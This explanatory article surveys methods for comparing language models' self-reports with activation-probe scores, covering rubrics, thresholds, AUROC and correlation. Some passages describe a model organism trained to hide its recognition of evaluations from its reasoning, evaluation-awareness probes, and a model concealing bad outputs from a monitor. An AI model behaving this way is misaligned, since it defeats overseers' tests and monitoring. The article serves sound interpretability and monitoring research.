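# Comparing Language Models' Self-Reports with Probe Scores: Judges, Thresholds, Prompts and Metrics

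## Why can a written answer and a probe score not be compared directly?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model as it processes an input. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. These vectors are called activations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the open-weight models that Ferrara (2026) tested in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, has 28 layers, and each of its activations contains 3,584 numbers.

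Researchers try to read information from a model's activations that its output text may leave out, such as whether the model has recognised a safety test or holds a secret word. Some methods return a number for each input. Others return a sentence, written either by the model when asked about itself or by a second model that describes the activations. A score of 2.4 cannot be compared directly with "I don't detect any injected thought", so researchers must turn the sentence into a number before they can tell which method works better. Different ways of doing this can give different results for the same sentences.

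### What each method returns

A probe is a simple classifier or direction, fitted on a model's activations, that returns a number for each input. In a linear probe the direction is a vector w with as many entries as an activation h. The probe multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product, and some probes add a constant b to it:

score = w · h + b

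For example, if an activation had three numbers instead of thousands, such as (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe's direction were (1, 0.5, 2) with no constant, the score would be (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 2) = 2.5.

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) takes the average over a model's correct attempts at a set of problems and subtracts the average over its failed attempts. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) does the same with text about testing and text about deployment, the ordinary use of a model by the public. It built a probe at each of 80 layers for each of six training sets and kept the best one from each set. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses logistic regression, the usual alternative, which learns the weights and the constant from labelled examples and converts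 the result to a number between 0 and 1. A raw dot product means little by itself, because 2.5 is high if most inputs score near 0 and low if most score near 10.

A self-report is what a model says, in words or as a stated number, when someone asks about its own state or computation. Lindsey (2026) collected many self-reports from Anthropic's Claude models for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Some are flat denials, and others hedge. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected something like an injected thought, guessed that the thought concerned language or perhaps poetry, and then doubted whether it had detected anything real. Somebody has to decide whether this answer counts as a yes. Lindsey also sampled the answers at temperature 1, a setting at which the same prompt can produce different text each time. A probe, by contrast, returns the same number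 whenever it receives the same activation.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in *Activation Oracles*. They run the model under study on a prompt and save its activations. Then they write a prompt for the oracle, with one placeholder token for each saved vector and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer they add each saved vector v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, rescaling v to the length of h:

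h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then writes its answer as any chatbot would. In one test, the models under study played Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word without stating it. The researchers gave the oracle activations from such a model and asked it for the word. It answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

In its summary of this work, Anthropic compares oracles to on-demand probes. Researchers must train a new supervised probe for each property, whereas they only need to ask an oracle a new question. But Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they report that the oracles often answer even when confidence is low. Written answers are therefore harder to use for measurement, because a guess can read like a well-grounded answer.

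### Knowing the right answer

Scoring any of these methods requires knowing what a correct output would have been. In concept injection, the experimenter adds a vector that represents a concept to the model's activations, and so knows which concept the model should report.

One of Lindsey's examples uses the concept "all caps". He recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt containing text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations on a control prompt to get a vector for the concept. He told the model that a "thought" might be injected into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations while it read the question and wrote its reply. The model reported an injected thought and related it to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

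Lindsey repeated the test with vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. He made each vector by taking the activations on "Tell me about" followed by the word and subtracting the average for other words. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials.

That figure would mean little if the model also claimed to detect thoughts when there were none. Experimenters count these false alarms in control trials, which some papers call sham trials, where they inject or hide nothing. Lindsey's production models (the versions that Anthropic offers to customers) gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Some variants, which Anthropic had given different later training so that they would refuse fewer requests, gave many.

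Injection is one of several sources of true labels. Another is a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its response when it recognises an evaluation, and to leave the recognition out of its written reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign then labels each run.

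### One row per item, one column per method

Once the labels exist, every comparison uses a table with one row per item, a column for the true label, and a column of scores for each method. Donnelly and colleagues made such a table for ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a tool that translates activations into vocabulary words, and an activation oracle. All of them used activations from before the model printed the sign, and none recovered the label reliably.

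Once the researcher has chosen which layer and tokens to read, a probe's column of scores can be filled in automatically, but a text method's column requires four further decisions.

- Who or what codes the text? A person can read each answer, or a judge model (a language model that grades text under a written rubric) can do it. Lindsey had a judge model check that the answer was affirmative and coherent, named the right concept, and reported the detection before it mentioned the word. The rule matters because, as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found, models often detect an injection and then name the wrong concept. Such an answer scores 1 under a rule about detection and 0 under Lindsey's.
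- Which answer format does the experimenter allow? The model may write freely, or it may have to pick from listed options, a format known as forced choice. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles asked openly for a secret word sometimes wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing at all. On the same samples, scoring a list of 20 candidate words found the right one in a third to a half of cases.
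- Where does the threshold lie? The threshold is the score above which an output counts as a yes. A model that answers "Yes" or "No" has an implicit one, because it writes whichever token has the higher raw score. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Better Activation Oracles* what this can hide. Their example is a task on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the question, and its accuracy was 0.50, no better than a coin. The gap between its raw scores for "Yes" and "No" nevertheless ranked the cases well.
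- How does the experimenter word the question? With the prompt that explained injected thoughts, Opus 4.1 never gave a false alarm. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 20% of answers were affirmative without any injection and 42% with one, and just 2 of 50 answers under injection suggested any awareness of the concept. Background text in the prompt matters too: *Latent Introspection* (2026) measured how far an injection raises the probability of "yes", and the size of the rise depended on which information document the model had read beforehand.

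### Ten items scored two ways

Suppose an experimenter runs ten trials on one model, four with an injected concept and six controls. On each trial, a probe scores the activations, and the model answers yes or no when asked whether it detects an injection. The experimenter records yes as 1 and no as 0.

| Item | True label | Probe score | Self-report | Report as a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | injected | 3.1 | yes | 1 |
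| 2 | injected | 2.4 | no | 0 |
| 3 | control | 1.8 | no | 0 |
| 4 | injected | 1.2 | yes | 1 |
| 5 | control | 0.6 | yes | 1 |
| 6 | control | 0.2 | no | 0 |
| 7 | injected | −0.3 | no | 0 |
| 8 | control | −0.8 | no | 0 |
| 9 | control | −1.1 | no | 0 |
| 10 | control | −1.9 | no | 0 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases, here the injected items, that a method marks as yes. The self-report marks two of the four injected items (1 and 4) as yes, so its TPR is 2/4 = 0.50. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases, here the controls, that a method marks as yes. The self-report marks one of the six controls (item 5) as yes, so its FPR is 1/6, or about 0.17.

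The probe has no TPR or FPR until somebody picks a threshold. At a threshold of 1.0, it marks items 1, 2, 3 and 4, three of them correctly, for a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.17. Raising the threshold to 2.0 removes the false alarm but also one correct detection, so the TPR falls to 0.50 and the FPR to 0.

Accuracy is the share of all items that a method gets right, so it depends on the mix of items. A method that always answered no would score 0.60 here, because it would be right on all six controls, and would score 0.96 with 96 controls and four injected items. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the true-negative rate (the share of negative cases that the method marks as no, or 1 − FPR). It gives a method that always answers no a score of 0.50 whatever the mix.

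| Method and threshold | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Probe, 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Probe, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Probe, 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Probe, −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Self-report | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. The probe's curve rises in steps from (0, 0), where nothing counts as a yes, to (1, 1), where everything does. The coded report has no threshold to adjust, so it gives only one point, at an FPR of 0.17 and a TPR of 0.50. The probe gives the same point at a threshold of 1.5, but the experimenter can lower that threshold to 1.0 and detect one more case without adding any false alarms.

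AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, condenses the whole curve into one number. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A paper on predicting the effects of genetic variants, *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, states the formula, where s₊ is the score of a random positive case and s₋ that of a random negative one:

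AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

An AUROC of 0.5 means chance ranking and 1.0 means perfect ranking. Four injected items and six controls make 24 pairs. In the probe's column, the injected item has the higher score in 20 pairs and there are no ties, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. In the report's column, the injected item scores higher in 10 pairs, lower in 2 and the same in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (10 + 6)/24, or 0.67.

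Half of the report's pairs are ties because a yes/no column contains only two values. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a guide for medical researchers, describes the resulting ROC curve as two straight lines that meet at a single cut-off point. The area under those lines always equals the balanced accuracy at that point, which is why 0.67 appears in both calculations. A model that detects 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm, roughly the record of Opus 4.1 at its best setting, would therefore have an AUROC of only 0.60. The probe's 0.83 reflects its ranking of all ten items, while the report's 0.67 reflects a single yes/no split. Coding the model's sentence as 1 or 0 removed any finer gradation in what it wrote.

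Ferrara found an extreme case of this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer on every scorable trial when asked whether anything in its computation had changed. Every pair of altered and control runs therefore tied, which made the AUROC exactly 0.500. Ferrara also asked the model how sure it was of that answer. Its stated confidence was lower when he had altered the computation, and it separated altered runs from control runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

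## Do the report and the probe measure the same thing?

Putting a report and a probe on one scale lets us calculate how well they agree, but that is useful only if they measure the same thing. A model's rating of its own happiness may depend on its activations after the question, while the experimenter took the probe's score from the reply before the question. The rating may also depend on the general tone of the conversation rather than on happiness in particular. Two methods that both distinguish safety tests from ordinary conversations may still rank the individual tests quite differently. Any of these mismatches lowers the correlation between the two scores, and a reader who sees only the correlation may wrongly blame the model's report or the probe.

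### Probe scores before and after a rating question

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared numeric self-reports with probes for four affective states: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). They tested eight open-weight models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each model they generated 100 ten-turn conversations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday tasks and interests, and they wrote the other 40 to bring out one end of a scale, such as a rejected job application for sadness.

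After each reply they asked the model to rate its state, for example how happy it was "right now", from 0 to 9. They asked on a copy of the conversation, so later turns contained no questions or ratings. Rather than sample a digit, they took the probabilities p(0) to p(9) that the model gave to the ten digits as the first token of its answer, and calculated the expected value:

rating = 0 · p(0) + 1 · p(1) + 2 · p(2) + … + 9 · p(9)

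In a conversation about moving house, for instance, LLaMA 3.1 8B answered 5 but also gave some probability to other digits, so its rating came to 5.29.

To build the probes, they had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once instructed to be happy (or interested, and so on) and once instructed to be the opposite. They used the difference between the two average activations, dividing each entry by its variance so that a few very large entries would not dominate. They then scored activations at four positions.

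| Position | Activations that the probe scores | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Average over the model's reply, before any question | The state that the rating should describe |
| Post | First token of the answer to the rating question | The state from which the model produces the rating |
| Next | First token of the model's next ordinary reply | Same kind of token as Post, without the rating question |
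| Start | First token of the reply that comes before the question | A single token before the question |

The rating was only weakly related to the Prior score. After adjusting for trends over the ten turns, a probe score one standard deviation (SD) higher went with a rating 0.02 to 0.11 SD higher, depending on the concept. At Post, the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 SD higher. Across the 32 model–concept pairs (eight models and four concepts), the association was positive and statistically significant in 13 pairs at Prior and 19 at Post. In those pairs, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the rating's variance at Prior and 13.6% at Post. Selecting significant pairs inflates both averages, so Martorell and Bianchi repeated the calculation over all 32 pairs and obtained 1.0% and 8.4%.

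During a conversation, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. The average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points between the first and tenth turns, while the Prior score for wellbeing fell by 0.63 SD. Interest and focus showed the same pattern. Both measures rose only for impulsivity.

Start and Next are single tokens, like Post, but their association with the rating was about as weak as that of Prior (0.02 to 0.14 SD at Start and −0.02 to 0.04 at Next). The stronger association at Post therefore can't be explained by Post being a single token and Prior an average.

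### What the question does to the activations

Martorell and Bianchi measured the effect of the question by comparing Post with Next:

displacement = (mean score at Post − mean score at Next) / SD of scores at Next

The median shift in scores was 3.1 SD, ignoring sign. A question about the length of the previous reply, which mentions no inner state, moved the scores just as far. The other questions tested produced similar shifts, with medians between 2.8 and 3.1 SD. The shift therefore seems to come from asking the model for a number in this format rather than from asking about feelings.

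A shift alone would not affect a correlation, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. But a threshold chosen on ordinary replies would not work at Post, because a shift of 3 SD would typically put almost every score on the same side of it.

The question also changed the order of the scores. The Start and Next scores, which come from consecutive replies with no rating question between them, had a median correlation of 0.50. The correlation between Post and Next was only 0.12 after the affective question and 0.15 after the question about length. Most of the differences between moments of a conversation had disappeared from the probe's score by the time the model began its answer. Some remained, since the correlation between the rating and the Post score grew from 0.14 in the first turn to 0.30 in turns seven to ten. If the question had completely erased the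 earlier state, the length of the conversation should have made no difference.

### Is the probe or the rating at fault?

A weak correlation could also mean that the probes did not measure the intended states. Martorell and Bianchi tested this in two ways that did not involve ratings. First, they steered the models by injecting a probe's direction while the model wrote. They gave a judge model pairs of replies steered in opposite directions and asked which sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. It chose correctly in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and concept, with a median of 82%. Second, they told the models to respond in, say, the happiest way possible (the "high" instruction) or the saddest, then deleted the instruction and scored the replies with the probes. The replies written under the "high" instruction had the higher average score in all 32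 pairs, and the difference was significant in 31.

The probes therefore respond to the tone of a reply, but they may measure the affect a model expresses rather than a state separate from its text. Martorell and Bianchi accept this limit but argue that a rating that fails to match even the affect of the model's last reply is still a poor measure of that affect.

Steering also changed the ratings. In 25 of the 32 pairs, the rating moved significantly in the expected direction, and the average change between negative and positive steering was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the concept. In two pairs, it moved in the wrong direction. As a control, the two smallest LLaMA models were steered along 20 random directions for each concept. In four of the eight cases, the probe's direction had a larger effect than any of the random ones.

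In an experiment on LLaMA 3.2 3B, steering only the tokens before the question barely changed the rating for three of the four concepts, although it moved the probe's score over the last reply by 9 to 16 SD. For the fourth, focus, it produced 29% of the effect of steering everything. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. At least in this one small model, the rating depended mainly on activations during the question and answer. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that these models use their earlier activations when producing a rating, although a model could in principle do so. Asking how the model felt "while writing your last response" raised the association with Prior by only 0.05 SD at most.

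Even the stronger correlation at Post does not show that a happiness rating is about happiness. The rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with each of the other three in only 9 of the 32 pairs, and matching ratings to probes at random would give 8 on average. A finer measure, the rating's association with its own probe minus its strongest association with another probe, was higher than in a shuffled control (p = .013), so the ratings are somewhat specific. Wellbeing did best, with its rating most strongly associated with its own probe in five of eight models. But in LLaMA 3.1 8B the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Similarity between the probes explains little of this lack of specificity, because most of their directions were not close to one another.

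The ratings also depended little on whose state the question was about. When Martorell and Bianchi asked the models to rate the user instead, those ratings had associations of 0.27 to 0.38 with the models' self-ratings. When they asked about "the assistant" in the third person, the associations were 0.31 to 0.44, only slightly higher for three concepts and lower for focus. Ratings that follow the general mood of a conversation would produce this pattern.

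These results may overstate or understate how far the rating reflects affect. The probe at Post uses activations from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly pick up the model's preparation to write a particular digit, which would make 13.6% an overestimate. The results may instead be too low because Martorell and Bianchi used one wording per concept, compressed all the models to 4-bit precision, and did not let them reason before answering. Agreement with the Prior score did not improve with size among the models they tested, but the largest, at 27 billion parameters, is far smaller than frontier systems. Other kinds of report may also work differently. In work on stated confidence that Martorell and Bianchi cite, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that a model forms the relevant representation while writing its answer and keeps it until someone asks.

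### When reading after the question is the right choice

Researchers sometimes use a question to change the activations deliberately. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) studied a method they call prompted probing. They worked at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o and aimed to monitor text for problems such as violence, harassment and false answers.

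For an ordinary probe, they ran the model on the passage and took the activation at the passage's last token. For a prompted probe, they pasted the passage into a new message as plain text, added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and took the activation at the last token of this longer prompt, just before the model would answer. They trained both kinds of probe using logistic regression on labelled examples. They also tested the model's own answer, measured as its raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No", which is one of several ways to get a graded score from a fixed-choice question.

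The labels came from outside the model. Experts had labelled 2,610 passages for types of restricted content. For false answers, the researchers sampled the model's replies to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. A language model then checked the replies against an answer key. A fourth task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

Prompted probes had a higher AUROC than ordinary last-token probes, especially with few labelled examples. They also generalized as well or better to new kinds of text, such as passages in other languages after training on English. With enough training data, both kinds of probe could outperform the model's own answer, most clearly at spotting false answers to SimpleQA questions. Combining the prompted probe with the model's "Yes" minus "No" score gave no real improvement over the better of the two. Once the model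 has read the question, its answer and its activations seem to contain much the same information about the passage, though a trained probe sometimes extracts it better.

Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather information about the concept from across the passage into the last token's activation. A probe on the original passage, without the question, can use only the information that its last token's activation already contains. This hypothesis fits the results, but they did not test the mechanism.

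This does not contradict Martorell and Bianchi, because the two studies concern different things. Whether a passage contains violence is a fact about the passage, so it stays the same even if the question alters the model's activations. But a model's interest while writing a reply is supposed to be a fact about the activations themselves, so a method that alters them can destroy what it was meant to measure.

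| Design | What the number describes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply, before any question | The model's state while it wrote the reply | Checking whether a later report is true of that state; monitoring at little extra cost |
| Probe at the start of the answer to a rating question | The state from which the model produces its rating | Studying how the model arrives at the number |
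| Prompted probe | What the model's activations contain about a text once someone has asked | Classifying texts or answers, with labels from an outside source |
| The model's own answer, without a probe | What the model will say about the text or about itself | Classifying texts without labelled examples; studying reports as behaviour |

Studies of deception have used the same idea, training probes on the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it lied. This can work well as a lie detector, but the score measures the model's reaction to the follow-up question, not necessarily its state while it was lying. Tillman and Mossing also point out a safety risk: if a model had learned to hide its own bad outputs from a monitor that shares its weights, the monitoring question might signal it to start hiding them. A probe on the original computation doesn't give the model that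 signal.

### Separating two groups and agreeing on each item

Even when a probe and a self-report measure the same state at the same moment, they can agree about groups of items but disagree about the items within each group. Suppose each scores three prompts from a safety test and three from ordinary use, with higher scores meaning "more like a test".

| Prompt | Source | Probe score | Report score |
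|---|---|---|---|
| A | test | 9 | 5 |
| B | test | 8 | 6 |
| C | test | 7 | 7 |
| D | ordinary use | 3 | 1 |
| E | ordinary use | 2 | 2 |
| F | ordinary use | 1 | 3 |

Both methods give every test prompt a higher score than every ordinary prompt, so both have an AUROC of 1.0. But within each group, they rank the prompts in opposite orders.

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures this kind of agreement. It replaces the scores in each column with their ranks and calculates the ordinary correlation between the ranks, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). ρ is −1 among the three test prompts and also among the three ordinary prompts. Over all six prompts it is +0.54, only because both methods separate the two groups. A correlation calculated over a mixture of two groups can therefore be fairly high even if the methods disagree about the order within each group.

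Rank correlation can miss a relationship that rises and then falls. Mutual information covers such cases, because it measures how much knowing one score reduces uncertainty about the other, whatever the shape of the relationship. For a probe score s and a report score j, each sorted into bins, the formula is:

I = Σ P(s, j) · ln [ P(s, j) / (P(s) · P(j)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of s and j. The result is 0 if the scores are unrelated. It is measured in nats, and learning the outcome of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats of information.

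In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) calculated both group-level and item-level statistics for six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt suggested that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an evaluator. They then scored 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 100 from MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model.

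Heidari and colleagues used only MASK for the item-level comparison. Each model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a judge model scored from 0 to 3 how strongly each response showed awareness of being in an evaluation. Across all layers of all six models, the rank correlation between probe score and judge score stayed below 0.19 in absolute value, and the mutual information stayed below 0.04 nats. As a baseline, they computed both measures with random directions in place of the probe. Every model's peak mutual information was within about 0.006 nats of its baseline. Only Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124) exceeded their baselines on rank correlation.

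Timing does not explain the weak agreement here. The values stayed close to those for random directions when the analysis was repeated with activations from the end of the response, so that the probe and the judge covered the same text.

The two statistics do not conflict, because the AUROC compares MASK with WildChat while the item-level figures compare MASK prompts with one another. MASK and WildChat also differ in topic, style and length. The probe could separate them partly by these differences, which would not help predict which MASK prompts lead a model to mention a test. Heidari and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the main explanation, since they matched the 16 training pairs in style and content. But a probe trained on matched pairs could still respond to style differences between the test sets.

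The judge's scores also put a low ceiling on both item-level statistics. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0, so nearly all items tie. If a share p of the responses scores above zero, the highest rank correlation that any probe could reach is roughly:

maximum ρ ≈ √(3 · p · (1 − p))

This gives about 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of responses scored above zero, and about 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where 0.17% did. Mutual information also has a ceiling, which depends on how much the scores vary. Based on the published score distributions, that ceiling is about 0.24 nats for Olmo3-32B and 0.014 nats for Nemotron3-49B. A value below 0.04 nats therefore can't be used to judge agreement for Nemotron3-49B, since even a perfect match would have been below 0.04. For the Qwen and Olmo models, the relationship could have been much stronger than the one measured.

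Heidari and colleagues also tried a second judge that scored responses from 0 to 100, which in principle allows finer distinctions. With this judge, the rank correlation for the four reasoning models peaked at 0.17 and the mutual information at 0.15 nats. The mutual information was higher than with the first judge, but the probe again had no meaningful advantage over a random direction. The two judges hardly agreed about which responses showed awareness. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was at most 0.09. With so little agreement on how to score the reports, a low correlation with the probe may reflect the judging as much as the model.

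Steering gave a different result from correlation, as it did for affective ratings. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "evaluation" end of the probe's direction, the average judge score rose by as much as 1.5 points on the 0–3 scale for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. At full strength, the added vector was as long as the average activation. A push that large can have an effect even if the direction's natural variation between prompts has little influence on what the model says.

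AUROC is the right statistic for sorting tests from ordinary use. To claim that a report and a probe track the same state, a researcher needs to show that the two scores agree across items within the same group, and to give the distribution of each score so that readers can tell how much agreement was possible.

### Labels that the text alone can predict

A report and a probe may agree item by item only because both follow the text. A model that reads about a rejected job application may give a low happiness rating because the text is sad, and the probe's score may be low for the same reason. Martorell and Bianchi found a hint of this in the first turn, where the correlation between the rating and the Start score was 0.27 for the 40 topics written to bring out a particular state and 0.13 for the everyday topics.

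In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose an input-only baseline to deal with this. They train a simple classifier on the model's layer-0 vectors, which the model looks up for each token before any layer has processed the text. These vectors show which words are present but contain nothing the model has computed from them in context. If the classifier predicts the labels as well as the model does, the model's success is no evidence that it has access to its own internal states.

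They applied the baseline to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who projected a model's activations onto a direction and split the results into two groups to create labels. The researchers then showed the model example sentences with these labels and asked it to label new ones. When the direction was the first principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most), the layer-0 classifiers matched or exceeded the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the model's success in that case may not show that it can report on its own activations.

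Other labels in the experiment came from a probe trained to recognise ethical violations. Singh and colleagues shuffled this probe's training labels before fitting it, which produced a direction with no obvious meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. This suggests that the model had been classifying the sentences by their content. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model might be able to report on meaningful directions in its activations but not on arbitrary ones.

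A second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), gave a similar result. They presented models with false statements that conflicted with what the models had learned, such as a claim that Rome is the capital of France. They measured from the activations how strongly the true and false beliefs were each present, sorted these strengths into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues gave their classifier only the layer-0 vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier's accuracy was 0.57 for the true belief and 0.50 for the false one, compared with 0.48 and 0.42 for the model itself. For Llama 3 70B the differences were smaller (0.50 against 0.46 for the true belief, and 0.55 against 0.54 for the false one). Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on simple properties such as how common a name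 is.

If the classifier matches the model, researchers cannot tell from the experiment whether the model uses anything beyond the text. A researcher who compares self-reports with a probe can control for the input-only prediction and check whether the report still helps to predict the probe's score.

Concept injection avoids the problem, since the experimenter can use the same prompt with and without the added vector. But the model may still be reporting something other than the label. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had shown Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, often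 reported an injection on these trials too. When Singh and colleagues gave them a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

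## How does a judge model turn a written answer into a score?

An experiment may produce tens of thousands of written answers, so researchers usually have a judge model score them and then average the scores into a rate. The rate depends on the wording of the rubric, the information the judge receives and the method of averaging.

### Separate codes for detecting and naming

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated Lindsey's injection experiment with 500 concepts, mostly on the open-weight model Gemma3-27B. They told the model that half the trials would include an injection, collected 100 answers with each concept injected, and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

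Under the detection rubric, the judge marks each answer YES or NO. An answer gets a YES if it is coherent and affirms that the tested model noticed an injected thought. Strong injections can make a model repeat one word or write gibberish, and such answers count as NO. The judge's prompt includes the question and the answer, but does not name the injected concept or indicate whether the trial was a control.

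A second rubric scores detection and identification together, so the judge also sees the concept. To pass, the answer must claim a detection and name the concept or something closely related, and the claim must not come after the name. Without this rule about order, a model could pass by writing "bread" because of the injection and then inferring from its own odd output that something had happened.

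The table applies both rubrics to some invented answers on trials with "bread" as the injected concept.

| Answer | Detection | Detection and identification |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | YES | NO |
| "I think I detect a thought about… bread?" | YES | YES |
| "Yes, I detect a thought about the ocean." | YES | NO |
| "Bread. Yes, I detect a thought about bread." | YES | NO |
| "No, just my usual thoughts about bread." | NO | NO |
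| "bread bread bread bread" | NO | NO |

From these codes, Macar and colleagues calculate a TPR and an FPR for detection, and a joint rate (the share of injected trials on which the model both claims a detection and names the concept). They also measure forced identification by starting the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and letting the model finish the sentence. The judge then uses a third rubric to check only whether the answer names the right concept. This measures the model's ability to name a concept separately from its tendency to claim a detection.

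At the best layer and strength, the average TPR was 38.2% and the FPR was 0%, but the model detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. The 0% FPR was measured on questions that began with a trial number from 1 to 10, and some numbers outside that range caused false detections. For example, "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report apples.

The joint rate can be much lower than the TPR. At half the injection strength, Gemma3-27B claimed a detection on 10.8% of injected trials and met the joint rubric on 4.6%. After Macar and colleagues suppressed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, the TPR rose to 63.8%, the joint rate to 24.1% and the FPR to 7.3%.

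The right rate to compare with a probe depends on the probe's task. A probe that separates injected runs from control runs does the same task as the detection code. Comparing that probe with the joint rate would penalise the self-report for failing to name the concept, which the probe does not do either.

### Why the two codes diverge

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ran the same kind of experiment with 821 concepts on two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Their judge, Claude 3 Haiku, coded each answer for coherence, detection and identification in a single pass. It coded up to 53.9% of Qwen's coherent answers as claiming a detection, depending on the layer, but Qwen's rate of correct identification never exceeded 13.9%. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%.

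Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect something unusual without reliable access to what it is, and then guess a common, concrete word.

Part of the evidence for this view comes from how the rubric defines a wrong guess. Under the rubric, the judge must be very lenient, accepting anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "hamburger" for "food", and coding a guess as wrong only if it has no connection with the concept. The wrong guesses are therefore, partly by definition, unrelated to the injected concepts. But the rubric does not explain why so many of them were "apple".

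Two further results support separating detection from naming. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, the detection rate hardly changed, but mentions of the correct concept became much rarer at the later layers. Some correct names therefore seem to come from the injection pushing the model to write the word. A judge that reads only the finished answer can't distinguish such a name from one the model reached by examining its own state.

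For this last experiment, the researchers replaced the judge's identification code with string matching, a search for the concept word, because they found the lenient judge sometimes too permissive. String matching gives the same result every time, but it misses synonyms and counts a denial such as "No, just my usual thoughts about bread" as a mention.

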